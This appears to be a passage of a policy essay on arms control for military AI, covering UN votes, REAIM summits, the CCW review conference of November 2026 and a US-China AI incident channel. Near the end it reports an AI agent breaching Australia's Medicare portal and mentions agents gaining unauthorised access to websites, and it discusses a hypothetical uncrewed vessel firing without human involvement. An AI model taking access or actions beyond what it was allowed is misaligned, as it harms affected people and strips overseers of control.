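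Governments have some reasons not to falsely claim that an attack was an accident. The claim becomes less believable each time a government makes it, and it requires the government to admit that it can't control its own weapons. States could also agree to require the same compensation and weapons recall whether or not an attack was intended. A government could then no longer avoid these by lying, although it could still avoid retaliation, which is the main benefit of the lie.

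Governments sometimes accept an excuse without believing it. In December 1937 Japanese aircraft sank the American gunboat USS *Panay* in China. Japan said it was a mistake, apologised and later paid about $2.2 million. Many American officials doubted the explanation, but Washington accepted it because it didn't want a war. A government could similarly avoid a war by accepting the claim that a software error caused an attack. This is good for crisis stability in the short term, but it may also teach an aggressor that small attacks have few consequences.

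### Whether restraint would favour cheaters

Some sceptics think the United States should not try to negotiate limits on AI at all. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress that AI could greatly increase a state's power. In a related article, they claim that China favours international controls partly because it intends to cheat and gain an advantage. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues more broadly that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the status quo, not stabilise it.

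The argument about cheating is strong where an agreement limits valuable software that nobody can inspect. If one side obeys and the other secretly doesn't, the honest side may be worse off than with no agreement. Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States. The argument doesn't depend on knowing Beijing's intentions, which are hard to establish from outside.

The argument is much weaker against hotlines and rules for encounters at sea. A government gives up little by answering a telephone, and other ships can see whether a vessel keeps its distance. Trachtenberg's argument also has less force here, because a government that wants to change the status quo may still want to avoid a war that starts by mistake at a time it didn't choose. The Soviet Union agreed to the hotline even though it shared few of the United States' political aims.

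A state can limit its own military AI even where verification is impossible. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, recommends this for nuclear systems because an international agreement would be hard to verify. Morrow found that unilateral restraint is rare in war, but he was studying restraint that could help an enemy. A government that keeps unreliable software away from its nuclear weapons protects itself from its own mistakes, and loses nothing if its rival is less careful. Delaying an uncrewed vessel's fire is harder to justify as self-protection, because the navy could lose a ship in a real attack as a result.

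## What states have agreed and what they have refused

A government can limit its own military AI alone, but it needs at least one other government to set up a hotline or agree on what "human control" means. Governments have used summit statements, votes at the UN General Assembly and talks on autonomous weapons to indicate what they would accept. None of these has yet produced a legally binding rule specific to military AI.

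General Assembly resolutions on weapons are recommendations, so a government can vote for one and then ignore it. A large majority is therefore weak evidence that states would accept binding limits. A vote against is stronger evidence of a government's position, because it shows that the government would rather look uncooperative than accept even a recommendation.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted three texts about military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

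| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Nuclear-armed states against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

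In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement mainly serves stability, one of UNIDIR's four objectives. It isn't legally binding, and neither country can inspect the other's command system. But each government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, so the agreement may hold without inspections. According to The Straits Times, Lora Saalman considers it an important point of agreement between the two countries.

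The 2024 statement covers the decision to launch but not the warning systems that would inform it. The Assembly's resolution on nuclear command is broader. It calls for human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system, including any parts that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. Such a rule could also apply to the kind of equipment that produced NORAD's false alarms, so it would do more for both stability and safety than the statement. But the resolution has little effect, because six of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except China, India and Pakistan, voted against it.

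The states that voted against the resolution probably don't want machines to launch nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use, and a year before the vote the United States and China endorsed human control. The opponents' reasons for voting no have to be inferred from what they have said and done elsewhere.

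One possible reason is the resolution's scope. A government that wants AI to search satellite data for missile launches might worry that critics would use the words "control and oversight" to challenge ordinary warning software. Another is the reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, since nuclear-armed states usually oppose pressure to disarm. On the same day, 45 states voted against a resolution on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

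The United States also objects to the UN's role. In February 2026 it voted against creating a UN scientific panel on AI, and its representative said AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to AP (2026). This objection may explain the American vote on nuclear command, but it doesn't explain the other states' votes very well, because Russia and America's European allies supported the panel. Britain and France seem more likely to have objected to the scope and the disarmament language. Russia has its own objection to new UN texts on military AI, which it stated most clearly in the debate on autonomous weapons.

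India has since endorsed the narrower principle. In October 2026 its delegate Manish Tewari told the Assembly's disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times, 2026). On AI in nuclear command, he said only that it "raises real questions". Governments seem much more willing to promise that a human will make the final decision than to accept rules about the software that informs it.

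Presidents Trump and Xi may have extended the principle beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, in which no "major military operation" would begin without a human. If the uncrewed patrol vessel fired on a cutter without human involvement, it would probably violate the first version but not the second, because a single shot is hardly a major operation.

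The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That sentence doesn't mention weapons. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the two sides would adopt "joint guardrails". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Because the agreement is known mainly from one official's television interview, neither government has much to hold the other to.

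Even a written version would need the kind of shared definition Jiang wants. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

### Military AI in general

The American position on UN discussions of military AI has changed. In 2024 the General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members consider disarmament texts before the final vote, approved a resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Only Russia and North Korea opposed it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In December 2025, after Trump had succeeded Biden, the United States voted against that year's text, as did Israel and Burundi.

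The 2024 resolution, introduced by the Netherlands and South Korea, mentioned the risks of arms races, miscalculation and escalation, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The 2025 resolution arranged informal discussions in Geneva. The resolutions touch on stability, safety and legality, but they don't limit any weapon or software, so there are no limits to verify. Informal discussions would barely constrain the American military, which suggests that Washington was objecting to the UN's role rather than to a particular restriction. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that in October 2026 Washington said the UN was not the right place to discuss military "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

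China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 that military AI could affect strategic stability and that weapons should remain under human control. At the Security Council in September, China called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, while the United States rejected global governance of AI, according to the Russian news site CNews.

China's support for limits may partly reflect its interests. Trump has warned that broad restraints could help China catch up, while Chinese officials accuse the United States of trying to preserve a monopoly. China also argues that AI safety should not become an excuse for restricting trade in technology. Each government therefore favours rules that suit its own position, as one would expect if states use arms control to seek advantage. But a state can support a rule for selfish reasons and still follow it,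 so self-interest alone isn't enough reason to dismiss China's proposals.

Russia is willing to address AI through the UN as long as weapons are left out. In November 2026, another committee of the Assembly approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. CNews reports that the text explicitly excludes military uses. Western governments objected mainly to its provisions on sharing technology. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how states view controls on military AI.

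Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which end with non-binding declarations. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both endorsed the declaration in The Hague in 2023, but only the United States did so in Seoul in 2024, and neither did in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Thirty-five of the 85 countries at the Spanish summit endorsed its principles, which concerned human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training.

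Those principles mostly serve safety and legality. Better testing and clearer command could also help stability, but the summits have no inspectors, so a government can call its testing thorough without showing it to anyone. The summits may mainly help willing governments compare their procedures. The next one is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

### American rules for autonomous weapons

The United States prefers to write its own rules. American forces must follow a 2023 Pentagon directive intended to keep autonomous weapons safe and lawful. It requires senior officials to approve most of these weapons before development and again before use. It also requires realistic testing and enough human judgment over the use of force, though how much is enough depends on the weapon and the situation.

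The directive's requirements do less to reassure a rival. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, which are likely to arise in a crisis. A new administration can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. Foreign governments can also read the directive but not the reviews of particular weapons.

Congress could make some of these protections harder to remove. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgment as the military adopts AI, but neither had passed by late November. The Pentagon is also expanding its autonomous forces. Frudd reports that on 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The expansion is consistent with the directive, which permits autonomous weapons, but it gives officials more weapons to review and more reason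 to approve them quickly.

### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Support for UN action on autonomous weapons has been almost constant. The first resolution, in 2023, won 164 votes in the First Committee, with 5 against and 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The December 2025 resolution also won 164 votes. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour in the First Committee in October 2026. That figure is provisional because the Assembly usually takes its final votes on these texts in December.

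States have voted for increasingly demanding texts, and supporters haven't lost many votes. The 2023 resolution asked governments for their views, while the 2025 text urged the experts on autonomous weapons to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". According to A News, the ICRC describes the October 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

The opposition has also changed. India voted against the 2023 resolution but not the 2025 one. The United States did not oppose the 2023 resolution but voted against the 2025 one, as did Israel, which had abstained in 2023. China and Türkiye abstained both times. Poland abstained in 2025, so the reluctance isn't limited to great powers or rivals of the United States.

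Russia opposed both. In 2023 its representative argued that the resolution would undermine the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its group of experts. Russia had a practical reason to prefer that forum. The convention's members decide by consensus, so Russia can block an agreement by itself, whereas it has only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly.

China has supported banning some autonomous weapons for years, but in 2022 it defined the unacceptable kind very narrowly. To qualify, a weapon must, among other things, operate without human control throughout its mission and be impossible to switch off. The patrol vessel would fall outside that definition if its navy could recall it by radio. China can therefore support a ban in principle while giving up few weapons that anyone is likely to build.

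### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's 128 parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of that year. Nearly 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's procedural objections forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings. Delegates reached a compromise on 21 November.

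States gave the group of experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. According to A News, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC said that governments had missed an opportunity. Both are right in a sense. The experts now have a mandate to develop the instrument itself, whereas before they were preparing elements of a possible one. But the states that opposed binding rules did not have to drop their opposition, and they can block a binding protocol in 2028 as they could in 2026.

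Accounts differ on who was most responsible for the weak result. Deutschlandfunk's *UNO-Gespräche über autonome Waffen enden ohne verbindliche Zusage* (2026) attributes it to Russian resistance, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names both the United States and Russia. The difference matters less under a consensus rule, because either country could have blocked a commitment to binding rules even if the other had dropped its objections.

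Support for binding rules was probably closer to support for the October resolution than the raw numbers suggest. The resolution won 163 votes in the Assembly, and nearly 100 states supported binding rules a month later, but the Assembly has 193 members and the convention has only 128. About 84% of the Assembly voted for the resolution, and if all the supporters of binding rules were parties to the convention, they made up more than three-quarters of it.

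An instrument under the convention would mainly promote legality, though measures such as testing would also improve safety. It would do less for crisis stability, because the experts' text largely leaves out peacetime incidents. States have not yet settled how they would check each other's compliance.

Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments dissatisfied with its talks did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind many countries and make the weapons less acceptable, which might influence even states that stayed out. But if the United States and China did not join, it would do little to prevent an accidental clash between their navies. Talks under the convention work by consensus, which gives every major power a veto. If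 the group does agree on a binding protocol, though, the major powers will have accepted its wording and will be more likely to join it.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have been more willing to talk to each other than to accept rules at the UN. They held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they discussed AI for the first time as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November.

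The channel serves stability, and part of it is easier to check than most promises about AI. Either government can call and find out whether anyone answers. It is harder to check whether the other side reports every incident and does so truthfully.

The US and China still have to decide what counts as an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo expects notification when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings, in the same article, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack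 that shuts down a hospital.

Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The patrol vessel's shot is neither, because it is an accident with a weapon already in service. It might count as serious physical harm under Chan's description, but a navy could argue that two deaths at sea should be handled through the existing military hotline. If the definition leaves this open, officials could lose time deciding which hotline to use.

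China seems to want fairly detailed rules. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the two sides need to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report one. It also proposes a shared scale for grading risks. Deadlines and penalties would make the reporting channel stronger than an ordinary hotline, but they would also require each government to admit embarrassing failures quickly.

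Triolo argues that both countries first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government can't report an incident that a company hasn't told it about. After OpenAI recorded its agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal, it took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government, and even a perfect line between two governments would not have helped during that time.

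Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. At the leaders' meeting on 19 November, both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough. The next dialogue was scheduled for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News, but it isn't clear whether it took place.

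Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. He still sees the dialogue as a useful confidence-building measure because it could help each government understand the risks.

The line may be less useful in a military crisis because it is part of the trade talks. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng, who chaired the September dialogue, both work mainly on economic policy. They are suitable people to discuss what a company's AI agent did to a website. But if an uncrewed vessel killed two sailors, the discussion would need people who could say whether anyone had ordered the shot and who could recall the other vessels. Neither side has said publicly that military officers will be on the line.
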